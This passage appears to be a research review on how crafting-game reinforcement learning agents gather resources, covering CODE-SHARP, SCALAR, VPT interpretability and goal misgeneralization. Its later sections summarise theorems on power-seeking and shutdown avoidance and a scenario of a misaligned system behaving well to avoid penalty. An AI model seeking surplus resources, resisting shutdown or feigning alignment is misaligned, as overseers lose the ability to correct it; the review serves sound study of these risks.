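A separate check keeps out skills the agent cannot learn yet. The language model picks at most two of ten proposals. The system then trains a copy of the network with these skills added and keeps a skill only if its success rate rises by more than five percentage points. This should also exclude skills the agent has already mastered, since they have no room to improve. In Craftax-Classic, the check rejected 7 per cent of the skills the language model had picked.

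### Results in Craftax-Classic and XLand-MiniGrid

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with two other methods in which a language model proposes goals. In ELLM, the model reads a description of the current situation and suggests goals, and the agent earns a reward for doing something similar. The version of OMNI in these experiments writes each task as a fixed sequence of states and rewards the agent only when it completes the whole sequence.

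All agents trained in Craftax-Classic for 100 million steps, with five runs per method. The researchers removed references to the game's 22 achievements from the language model's input for CODE-SHARP and OMNI, then tested the agents on those achievements. The table also includes flat reward programs, which list every step from the beginning instead of calling other skills. For example, the flat program for mining stone lists mining wood, placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe. Figures are average success rates in per cent.

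| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | Flat programs | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 89.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 99.9 | 99.4 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Collect stone | 99.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 69.9 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7 | 53.2 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5 | 1.2 | 97.3 | 86.3 |
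| Wake up after sleeping | 0.0 | 0.8 | 85.0 | 0.3 |
| Median of all 22 | 94.8 | 38.9 | 8.1 | 15.8 |
| Mean of all 22 | 67.2 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 39.2 |

CODE-SHARP's median is six times OMNI's, but its mean is only 1.7 times as high. The median favors CODE-SHARP because a little over half of the achievements are items or materials that it gets almost every time. CODE-SHARP does much worse than ELLM at sleeping and fighting zombies.

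Oddly, CODE-SHARP does worst at collecting wood, the easiest task. The problem must lie in the programs or the scoring rather than the trained network, because the agent makes a wooden pickaxe, which requires wood, 99.9 per cent of the time, and the flat programs scored 100 per cent on wood with the same network. CODE-SHARP scored each achievement by running the discovered skill with the most similar name, which may have been a poor match in some runs.

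The comparison with flat programs is the most informative one for gathering, because the network has the same abilities in both cases and only the instructions differ. With flat programs, the success rate for an iron pickaxe falls from 95 to 17 per cent. A flat program can't adapt at each step, for instance by sending the agent back for wood it has spent, and the language model made more mistakes when it had to write out the whole list. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but it shows that an agent can gather well and still fail because it gathers at the wrong time.

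XLand-MiniGrid is a grid world in which the agent can carry only one object at a time and the rules for combining objects change from one episode to the next. The same goal can require different materials in different episodes, so a fixed list of steps is often wrong. Over 20 test goals, CODE-SHARP had a median success rate of 79 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for ELLM, 6 per cent for the flat programs and 2 per cent for OMNI. To get a red key, the agent may need any one of 18 possible rules. CODE-SHARP's agent succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for ELLM's.

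### A longer run with 90 skills

In a larger experiment, Bornemann and colleagues used the full version of Craftax, which has underground levels, and trained for two billion steps, or about three days. Over three runs, the language model created an average of 90 skills. It also improved about 20 skills per run, raising their average success rate from 24 to 41 per cent. Many of the improvements corrected the order of requirements. For example, one program for killing an orc had sent the agent into the dungeon before it had made a sword.

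The researchers tested the agent on four long tasks with up to 11 steps each. The network had never trained on these tasks or on the game's rewards, but a language model wrote a plan for each task, listing which skills to use. The table compares the agent's results with those of two others, one trained on the game's rewards and then on each task, and one trained only on the task. Scores are geometric means of the success rates for the steps.

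| Task | CODE-SHARP | Trained on the game, then the task | Trained on the task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 58.1 | 5.3 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 | 38.2 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 | 4.7 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 50.5 | 47.9 | 12.2 |

With the same plans, flat programs averaged 14.1. In the crafting task, CODE-SHARP's agent made the wooden pickaxe in 93 per cent of attempts, the stone one in 88 and the iron one in 76. The agent that trained only on the task did better with the wooden and stone pickaxes, at 99 and 98 per cent, but never made an iron one. It had evidently learned to gather wood and stone but had no way to get from there to iron. The researchers kept all the agents' health from falling so low that they died early.

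### SCALAR and the cost of gathering too much

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model write skills with requirements, but starts from one final goal, such as collecting a diamond. An ordinary planning program puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains them one after another. All the skills share a network layer, and each has its own layers above it. Once the agent reached the step of killing eight orcs, it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time with one or two shared layers, compared with about 50 per cent with entirely separate networks or a single shared network.

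SCALAR gathers in bulk. In one example, the plan for a stone pickaxe begins by collecting seven pieces of wood, enough for a table and two pickaxes. This avoids the repeated trips in CODE-SHARP's programs, but it depends on a good estimate of the total needed.

The language model first estimated that the agent needed 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before going for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. The estimates were based on recipes like Minecraft's, and the prompt also called for slightly high numbers for safety. After the first successes in training, SCALAR gives the language model records of what the agent used, and the model corrects its estimates. Without this correction, the agent got a diamond in 67 per cent of episodes instead of 88. Gathering the surplus took training time away from later steps.

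This is the clearest measurement so far of an agent gathering more than its goal requires. The surplus came from a mistaken number in the plan rather than a general tendency of the network to over-gather, and it disappeared when the number changed.

A plan can also specify too few resources. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed a crafting table to require three pieces of wood instead of two, SCALAR's success rate with diamonds fell to 0.7 per cent, then recovered to 87 per cent after the language model corrected the plan. A flat agent's success rate barely changed, falling from 35 to 33 per cent. It may usually have had extra wood when it placed a table, but confirming this would require checking its inventory.

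The corrections work only because the network sometimes does more than the plan specifies. In another test, an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron, but the plan included only one. The agent still got a diamond in 5 per cent of episodes, and in those episodes it had collected more iron than planned. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, the network for a crafting step can pick up a missing material if some is nearby. If that happened here, the network gathered iron unprompted, since that skill's reward is for the pickaxe and not for the iron. Alternatively, an earlier skill may have picked up a spare piece by luck.

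SCALAR makes few things that its goal doesn't need. When the goal was a diamond, it almost never made a sword, while the flat agents made wooden and stone swords in over 80 per cent of episodes. However, the flat agents had good reason to make swords, because they were rewarded for every achievement. When an iron sword required three pieces of iron, one flat agent's success rate with diamonds fell from 35 to 3 per cent, probably because making the sword used iron it needed for the pickaxe. SCALAR's success rate stayed at 88 per cent.

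Because of this narrow focus, SCALAR entered the dungeon less often than most of the flat agents. Those agents had learned to fight while earning rewards unrelated to the dungeon, so some behaviour that looked unnecessary for one goal was good practice for another.

SCALAR's advantage with diamonds also comes partly from having a single goal. The best flat agent got a diamond 47 per cent of the time, but it had 22 achievements to learn. When Bornemann and colleagues gave CODE-SHARP's agent extra training on diamonds alone, its success rate rose from 16 to 63 per cent. A SCALAR agent with a similar type of network reached 45 per cent, and SCALAR's best version reached 88 per cent.

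### Agents that learn when to gather

In CODE-SHARP and SCALAR, written instructions determine when the agent gathers. Some other recent hierarchical agents have to learn this timing. In *HERAKLES*, a high-level policy built on a language model chooses low-level skills to reach 17 goals in Crafter, and no program forces it to get wood before placing a table. But the policy may already have learned from the language model's training text that a table requires wood. The agent may also already be carrying the wood, as in "Simon Says".

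An agent without a language model would be easier to interpret. Harvey and colleagues trained one in Craftax, but with options they had extracted from recorded play. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes an agent that learns skills which can call earlier skills, and a simplified world model that it uses for planning. It mastered more goals in a sequence than a goal-conditioned network that shared its weights across goals, although simpler agents were sometimes ahead early in training. If such an agent learned in a crafting world that a pickaxe requires wood, that knowledge would come from its own experience.

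*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a much smaller crafting world, with wood, stone and hammers. Its agent's higher level learns from rewards when to run an option and when to take a single action. The method also records every change in how much wood and stone the agent holds, so a researcher could count how much it gathers for each goal from these records.

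## What is known about gathering inside the networks

A flat agent that walks to the nearest tree for both planks and sticks may have one gathering skill or two very similar ones. Its network could use one circuit (a group of connections that together do a job) for both goals, or a separate circuit for each goal that produces the same key presses. Its success rates would look the same either way. Testing the agent in unfamiliar places gives some indirect evidence, but two circuits that learned from similar screens may succeed and fail in the same places. To tell which it has, researchers have to examine the network, and preferably change it.

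Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks with the same output can be organized very differently inside. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training. The evolved network was fairly close to having one component for each feature of the picture, while the trained one was disorganized. They call an ability "fractured" when a network has redundant copies of it and uses them in different contexts. If an agent's wood-gathering skill were fractured, practice at gathering wood for planks might not improve its gathering for sticks. Networks that draw one picture are very different from game-playing agents, so the example shows only that fracturing can happen.

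### Inside VPT

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined the version of VPT trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Its network has four layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head sets how much each recent frame counts, and VPT's memory holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The researchers plotted these weights during play, then switched off parts of the network and altered what the agent saw.

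Together, the attention heads always gave a lot of weight to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the frame in which a block broke. Jucys and colleagues suspect that the older frames help the agent keep track of its progress in a task that takes three to ten minutes. When they erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop a single log and never crafted anything.

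Some attention heads respond to particular moments in the routine. Head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2) shifts its attention to the current frame when the agent looks up, which it does to reach the higher logs of a tree. Head 3.3 produces a distinctive pattern whenever the agent is about to open a crafting table. This pattern appears several times in an episode, presumably for different tools, which is weak evidence that one component serves several steps.

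The researchers found that none of the heads' 8,192 outputs controls chopping on its own. They switched off each output in turn, for every frame of a 15-second recording, and the agent's actions changed noticeably only where it was already undecided. In front of a tree, the agent often attacks with a probability above 99.99 per cent, and switching off any single output made no difference there.

A cruder method worked better. The researchers recorded the activity of an early layer when VPT faced a tree, subtracted the activity for an empty field, and added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent then kept punching the air where there were no trees. When they reversed the sign, it didn't punch a tree right in front of it. But adding the difference also made the agent lose other abilities, so it affected more than gathering. And since this version of VPT has only one final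 goal, these experiments can't show whether VPT would use the same chopping skill for several goals.

### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognize trees by superficial features, so they tested it with villagers, computer-controlled Minecraft characters who sometimes wear brown. They first looked for villagers already standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but gave up when they ran away. They then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, held in place by four invisible blocks, and left the leaves and logs above it. VPT usually attacked the villager, and in roughly 30 per cent of episodes it killed it, which takes about 20 punches. In one run, VPT then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although it had collected nothing.

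They followed this up in several ways:

- With two such villagers at equal distances, VPT went left in about half of roughly 100 runs and right in about half. In a few runs it passed both and headed for trees farther away.
- They mapped which parts of the screen most affected the agent's output. From a distance, a tree's leaves seemed to matter more than its trunk. When VPT faced a real tree and a villager-tree, the real one had slightly more influence.
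- They blocked every attack to which the agent gave a probability below 99 per cent. It then left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck when it tried to dig down.

The last result suggests that the network registered some difference between the villager and a tree, but not enough to stop it from attacking.

The cue for gathering therefore seems to be largely visual, something like a brown upright shape beneath leaves. An agent using this cue could collect wood reliably without representing what wood is for. But Jucys and colleagues do not report the most useful control, the same villager held in the same place with no leaves overhead. They also left real logs above the villager, so the agent may have hit the villager partly because it stood below logs. In one recording, the agent punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped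 those logs.

VPT's gathering usually depends on what it is carrying. When researchers gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode, it crafted with them in most episodes. In one episode it instead opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees, but the researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

STEVE-1, which Lifshitz and colleagues adapted from VPT, made a similar error in a brief trial. When Jucys and colleagues placed it in a village and asked it to "chop trees", it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses often contain logs, so this may have been a reasonable way to get wood, though not to chop trees. The behavior suggests that a request for wood can lead the agent to chop things that only partly resemble a tree.

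Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained copy of VPT, and they compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. A copy that started from different random weights might ignore the villager.

### Finding the weights behind a function

A more systematic method comes from Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They take a trained network, freeze its weights, and learn a mask that keeps or removes each one. The masked weight is

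$$w_i' = w_i\, b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \sigma(l_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the original weight and $\sigma$ turns the adjustable number $l_i$ into a probability. Training changes only the $l_i$. It rewards the masked network for performing one chosen function and adds a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, that pushes towards removing weights. What remains at the end is the part of the network that the function needs. Inverting the mask removes that part and leaves everything else, so the researchers can test what the network can still do.

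In their clearest experiment, a network receives four numbers and must calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both sums use the same operation, so an efficient network would learn addition only once. The table shows percentage accuracy after they removed the weights needed for $a+b$. Before the removal, every network scored 100% on both sums.

| Network | $a+b$ | $c+d$ |
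|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20 | 94 |
| Recurrent, both sums together | 2 | 100 |
| Recurrent, one sum at a time | 4 | 96 |

The networks could still add the second pair almost perfectly, so they had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because routing is difficult. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format and send each answer to the right output, which may be harder than learning to add again.

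Csordás and colleagues tested networks on arithmetic, written commands, mathematics problems and image classification, but not on crafting. In the arithmetic task, the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, and the researchers found that this affected sharing more than the similarity of the tasks did. There is good reason to expect more sharing in a crafting agent, because it sees the same kind of screen and uses the same controls whether it is gathering wood for planks or for sticks, and so has less routing to learn.

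*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used similar masks on vision and language models. One task was to find the odd one out among four images, where the rule was that one shape had to be inside another and touching it. In many models, removing the part that handled "inside" damaged that function much more than it damaged "touching". This shows that networks often keep different functions apart, which Csordás and colleagues had also found to some extent. It doesn't show whether a network uses the same part for the same function in two contexts, but it makes it more plausible that one could disable gathering without disabling everything else.

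### Shared parts in other agents

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) report the closest test so far on goal-conditioned agents. One of their agents collects objects of a requested colour in a grid world, and another steers a simulated underwater vehicle to a crab, a shell or an octopus. They learned a mask for each goal. In the grid world, 96.8 per cent of the weights kept by at least one mask were kept by every mask, and under water the figure was 98.2 per cent. Only about 1.5 per cent belonged to a single goal, and more than four-fifths of those connected the goal input to the next layer.

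The goals may share less than this overlap suggests, because the masks removed only 12.8 per cent of the weights in the grid world and 33.4 per cent under water. If each of the four grid-world masks had kept a random 87 per cent of the weights, about 58 per cent would have appeared in all four. The actual overlap is well above that, but masks that keep so many weights may include many that a goal hardly needs. The underwater figure is also hard to interpret because that agent performed about equally poorly on all its goals. These agents only had to find things, without gathering one item to make another.

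*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that one sub-skill can serve several tasks. The researchers trained networks to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured places in a set order. The training data did not label the agents' subgoals, yet in the grid world a simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the network's activity, with accuracy rising up to the fourth of six layers. For each subgoal, the researchers then trained a small add-on that altered activity in the middle of the network. When they switched the add-ons on in new orders, the network completed longer tasks that it had never seen, with a high success rate. The same "go to blue" add-on worked wherever blue came in the sequence. Because the researchers trained the add-ons separately,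 this is stronger evidence that the network can support a reusable skill than that it was already using one.

Being able to read information from a network does not show that the network uses it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which explains how a network plans in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, criticizes much earlier work on game-playing networks for examining only what the networks represent.

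Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, come closest to examining the tech tree. They studied an agent trained in Craftax-Classic on rewards for all 22 achievements, and altered one part of a scene at a time to see how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. The network had evidently learned what the stone and iron pickaxes are for. In 95.6 per cent of cases, the estimate was highest when the scene had both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. For iron and the stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7 per cent.

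Materials in the inventory generally lowered the estimate. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late inventory gave the lower estimate in both scenes in 89.1 per cent of pairs. Each achievement pays only once, so a full inventory is a sign that few rewards remain. The estimate leaves out the reward the agent has already earned for collecting wood, so a lower estimate doesn't mean the agent avoids wood. The method also works badly for common materials. With stone in view, holding a wooden pickaxe usually lowered the estimate, even though the agent needs one to mine stone. Wood would probably cause the same problem.

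Work on robots gives a reason to doubt that a familiar-looking action is always a general skill. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it during another. One model then followed the first task's path in 99.6 per cent of episodes, and two others did so in 52 and 57 per cent. On a real arm, when the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres before such a replay, the gripper still went to the recorded position. The inserted activity may largely fix the movements, so these replays are weak evidence about what a policy does without it. In a test with no inserted activity, one policy that reliably put a soup item in a basket put it on the floor when the basket was moved five centimetres. This is stronger evidence, because a general placing skill should still have worked.

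### Disabling the wood weights

These methods could directly test whether a flat agent uses one wood-gathering skill for different goals. The test needs a goal-conditioned network with some goals that need wood, such as a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword, and some that don't, such as drinking. Matthews and colleagues have released code for training such agents in Craftax. Their LEO network would be a poor choice, because its goals share every layer but the last by design. The ordinary network, which takes the goal as an input, would be a better choice because it could have learned either a shared skill or separate ones.

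The experiment would go as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network and learn a mask for the stretch between an empty inventory and the first wood, with the pickaxe as the goal.
2. Learn a second mask for walking to water and drinking, and set aside the weights that both masks keep. These probably handle vision and walking.
3. Disable the remaining wood weights, and check that the agent stops gathering wood for the pickaxe but can still drink.
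4. Change the goal to the sword, start again with an empty inventory, and count the wood.

Suppose the agent normally gathers four pieces of wood for either tool, but after step 3 gathers none for the pickaxe. If it also gathers none for the sword, the two goals share a gathering skill. If it still gathers four for the sword, it has a second copy of the skill, like the networks that had learned addition twice. A result in between would suggest partial sharing. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found something similar in models that handle images and text, where the most important shared neurons tended to serve particular combinations of tasks rather than all of them. An experimenter should therefore test many wooden items, and remove an equal number of random weights for comparison.

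The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that disabling weights could make one shared gathering skill look like two. Most of the weights specific to one goal came directly from the goal input. If the experimenter disabled those weights for the pickaxe, the agent would no longer receive that request properly, so it would stop gathering for the pickaxe but continue for the sword. The mask should therefore leave the weights from the goal input intact.

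No one appears to have published an experiment that disables the weights for one goal's sub-skill in a crafting agent and tests whether the other goals lose it too. Liu and colleagues came closest. They compared which weights their goals shared, but did not run this test. They wrote in April 2026 that they knew of no earlier study of the internal structure of this kind of multi-task network.

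## Whether a shared gathering skill amounts to a habit of acquiring means

An agent that uses one gathering skill for planks, sticks and beds may fetch wood only when it needs wood, or it may have learned to fetch wood whatever its goal. There are reasons to expect training to produce such a habit, but also to think that reusing a skill is poor evidence of one. The most direct evidence comes from mazes with keys and chests, in which agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

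### How eight goals can set the habits of ten

When most of an agent's goals require wood, training on them can teach it to go to the trees even when its current goal doesn't. Further training does little to correct this if the unnecessary trip barely lowers the agent's reward.

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, turned a similar process into a training method, so one can calculate how strong the effect would be. Each task $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, and a shared default policy $\pi_0$ trains alongside them. The system maximizes

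$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( R_i(a_t,s_t) - c_{\mathrm{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - c_{\mathrm{Ent}} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) \right)\right].$$

$R_i$ is the reward for task $i$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The term with $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes a task policy for departing from the default policy, much like InfoBot's penalty. The last term, an entropy term, rewards each policy for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. Training also moves the default policy toward the average of the task policies.

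Suppose eight of ten equally common tasks need wood and the other two need a drink. At the start, the agent can head for the trees or the lake. The eight wood policies always choose the trees and the two drinking policies choose the lake, so the default chooses the trees with probability 0.8.

Now let the drinking policies adjust to this default. If there is no entropy term, and fetching wood first costs a drinking agent an amount $d$ of reward, its best policy satisfies

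$$\frac{\pi(\text{trees})}{\pi(\text{lake})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{trees})}{\pi_0(\text{lake})}\; e^{-d/c_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $c_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.1$, the ratio is $4 \times e^{-1} \approx 1.5$, so the drinking agent goes to the trees first 60 per cent of the time. This raises the default's probability of choosing the trees to 0.92. At the next adjustment, the drinking agent goes to the trees first 81 per cent of the time, and the default rises again. The table shows the final percentage of drinking episodes that begin with a trip to the trees.

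| Reward lost by fetching wood first | After one adjustment | In the end | In the end, with an equally strong entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Without the entropy term, the drinking agents always end up fetching wood first if the trip lowers their return by less than $c_{\mathrm{KL}} \ln 5$, or 0.16. The 5 appears because one task in five needs no wood. If it were one in a hundred, the limit would be $c_{\mathrm{KL}} \ln 100$, or 0.46. This habit therefore spreads most easily when unnecessary gathering lowers the return only slightly and few goals can be reached without wood.

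Teh and colleagues added the entropy term to prevent a related problem. If one task is easy and the agent solves it first, every task policy can settle on that solution before the harder tasks have yielded any reward.

The calculation shows that a shared default can produce surplus gathering, but the surplus comes from a penalty the designers chose. An ordinary goal-conditioned network has no such penalty. It shares weights across goals, which might have a similar effect, but the formula doesn't apply to it.

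The benefits of a default also depend on the tasks. Distral learned faster and scored higher than the usual ways of training in eight mazes, and it did best on four navigation tasks. On eight laser-tag levels, which differed more from one another, it clearly beat a single network trained on all the levels but was not significantly better than separate agents for each level. The default is also broader than a single tendency. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023), which builds on Distral, describes it as more or less the union of the task policies. In the example, the default at first still heads for the lake one time in five.

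### Theorems about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also gives a mathematical argument that most goals favour acquiring means. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open.

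Suppose an agent can end an episode with a drink, or it can get wood and end with planks, sticks or a chest. If we assign rewards to the four endings at random and ignore how long they take, the best ending requires wood three times out of four. This is because for every assignment in which the drink is best, swapping its reward with that of the planks, the sticks or the chest gives three assignments in which the agent should get wood.

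This result concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to learned policies for future work. It also doesn't support the idea that a single agent has a habit of gathering. An optimal agent whose goal is a drink goes straight to the lake if fetching wood would delay it, so gathering wood regardless of the goal would not be optimal. The theorem implies that agents with many different goals would gather wood, each because its own goal calls for it.

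*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices. If there are several ways to redirect it toward actions that keep options open for every way to redirect it away from them, most goals will lead it to those actions. The result covers some procedures that learn from experience and are far from optimal.

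Not every trained agent meets the condition. STEVE-1 rarely made planks when given only that final goal, because it did not collect the wood. Changing its goal from a flower to planks changes what it does in the inventory menu but doesn't send it to a tree, so a theorem about retargetable agents would not imply that it gathers.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how training affects these incentives. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

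Suppose shutting down is best under some goal. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it could return to certain other states repeatedly. Shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of them gives a goal under which the agent should avoid shutdown. Because none of these states occurred in training, the new goal fits the training behaviour just as well. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when $n = 9$.

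Training determines what an agent does only in the kinds of situation that training covers, and this applies to gathering too. An agent that has never had more wood than it needed has received no feedback on what to do with a surplus. The percentage does not carry over to gathering, because the proof is about shutdown and assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the random choice of goal. In a crafting world, an agent with a full inventory is usually still in a familiar forest.

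Tarsney also points out that one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. Turning four planks into a crafting table makes a pickaxe possible but uses up planks that could have gone into a chest. Someone who knew only that the agent favours power could not predict whether it would make the table or save the planks for a chest.

### Why reuse is weak evidence

Walking is a more widely shared skill than gathering wood. Almost every goal in Minecraft requires it, and an agent with many goals would probably walk the same way for all of them, but nobody would call this a drive to walk. In Teh and colleagues' illustration of a default policy, the goals lie at random places in two rooms joined by a corridor. The default learns to keep going in the same direction along the corridor, because an agent that has entered it usually needs to reach the other end. This routine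 is worth sharing across goals, and it doesn't involve any desire to be in the corridor.

Unlike walking, gathering wood builds up a stock and leaves less for other players. That makes surplus gathering more important to detect, but it doesn't make reuse of the gathering skill better evidence of it.

In a hierarchical agent, it also matters which component would have the habit. In policy sketches, the sketch determines whether the "get wood" module runs. A learned controller could have a habit of calling "get wood" first under every goal, but the evidence for that would be the controller's choices, not the fact that several goals call the same module.

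Another major reason agents gather so often in these worlds is that the worlds' designers made so many items require wood. One fair objection is that the real world also has resources that are useful for many purposes, such as money, though nobody designed it to encourage hoarding. But this shows only that such resources are useful, not, in Thorstad's terms, that agents are likely to pursue them.

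Some alignment researchers go further and consider goals pursued purely as means safer than final goals. An agent that wants wood to make a bed has a reason not to use up its wool while getting the wood. If it expects other goals later, or works with other agents, it also has a reason to leave useful things easy to find. An agent that wanted only wood would have no reason to do either.

That account is plausible for an agent that tracks its larger goal while gathering, but many gathering skills in crafting agents have no access to that goal. The "get wood" module receives no description of the task, so it has no information that the wool matters. It would spare the wool only if training happened to produce that behavior or if the controller intervened.

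### How a means could become an end

A person may start saving money for a house and keep saving long after buying one. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, uses the term intrinsification for the corresponding process in AI systems, in which a system may come to value certain conditions for themselves if they often coincide with success.

Training could make gathering a habit because it strengthens whatever behavior led to reward, whether or not the reason for it was sound. For example, an agent might learn the rule "go to the nearest tree" or the rule "go to the nearest tree if the goal needs wood". As long as every goal needs wood, the two rules earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the second. Some alignment researchers think that, similarly, if many of a more capable system's tasks involve acquiring resources or influence, it may come to seek these for their own sake as well as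 for its users' purposes.

One objection is that the distinction is unclear inside an agent. An agent has to stop weighing reasons at some point and act, and a well-practised routine for fetching wood will look automatic in either case. Keeping a reserve can also be sensible for an agent that doesn't know its next goal. Both points are right, so stocking up is not enough to show that an agent values wood for itself. The difference should appear when more wood can no longer help with any goal and the agent can tell that it can't.

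*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another way training might reinforce such goals. In its scenario, a system with misaligned goals behaves well because it predicts that its supervisors would otherwise penalize it, and the high rewards it earns reinforce those goals. The crafting agents provide no evidence for or against this, since the scenario requires an agent that reasons about its supervisors.

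### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when a means becomes too plentiful. An agent moves through mazes that contain keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and opening a chest uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. It also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

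Langosco and colleagues class this as learning an instrumental goal instead of the intended one. They describe the agent as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this behaviour was easier to learn because the agent had chances to collect keys more often than it was rewarded for opening chests.

The agent gathered more keys than it needed, with no reward for gathering them. This makes it a clearer case of a habit of acquiring means than OpenAI's "Simon Says", where the reward for collecting easy items could distract the agent from requests. But the key-gathering agent never came across a useless key in training, so taking every key worked well and it had no chance to learn when to stop. One can describe the result as a preference for keys or as a missing stopping condition, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The agent's attempts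 to reach the inventory display suggest that it was partly responding to the picture of a key, which is cruder than planning to accumulate resources.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes similar agents in a game where they collect apples and can pick up shields that protect them from monsters. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Once the monsters are gone, more shields are useless, so the agent has a reason to stop collecting them partway through an episode. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples in 200-step episodes than agents trained on the full length. Training on 100-step episodes removed almost all of the difference, because those agents had experienced situations without monsters.

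### How much experience of surplus an agent needs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game as a simpler grid world and varied how often the training mazes had more keys than chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, as did all the test mazes.

Agents with ordinary training kept collecting too many keys until about 10 per cent of their training mazes had a surplus. The result therefore held in a different game and despite some contrary experience. But it disappeared with enough of that experience, which would be surprising if the agents had acquired a fixed preference for keys.

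Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a little contrary experience may not be enough. Suppose the highest possible score in any maze is 1, and a surplus occurs in 1 per cent of training mazes. Even if an agent scored zero in those mazes, its average would fall by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore leave the problem in place.

Another tested remedy trains the agent more often on mazes with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so it trains on those mazes more often. With the best possible score calculated exactly, the most flexible version of this remedy worked even when only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys.

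Without those calculations, they had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a maze. This underestimated regret where chests were rare, because the agent seldom did well there by chance. With this estimate, the same flexible version did worse than ordinary training. An agent that always over-gathers may never score high enough for the estimate to show how much it is losing.

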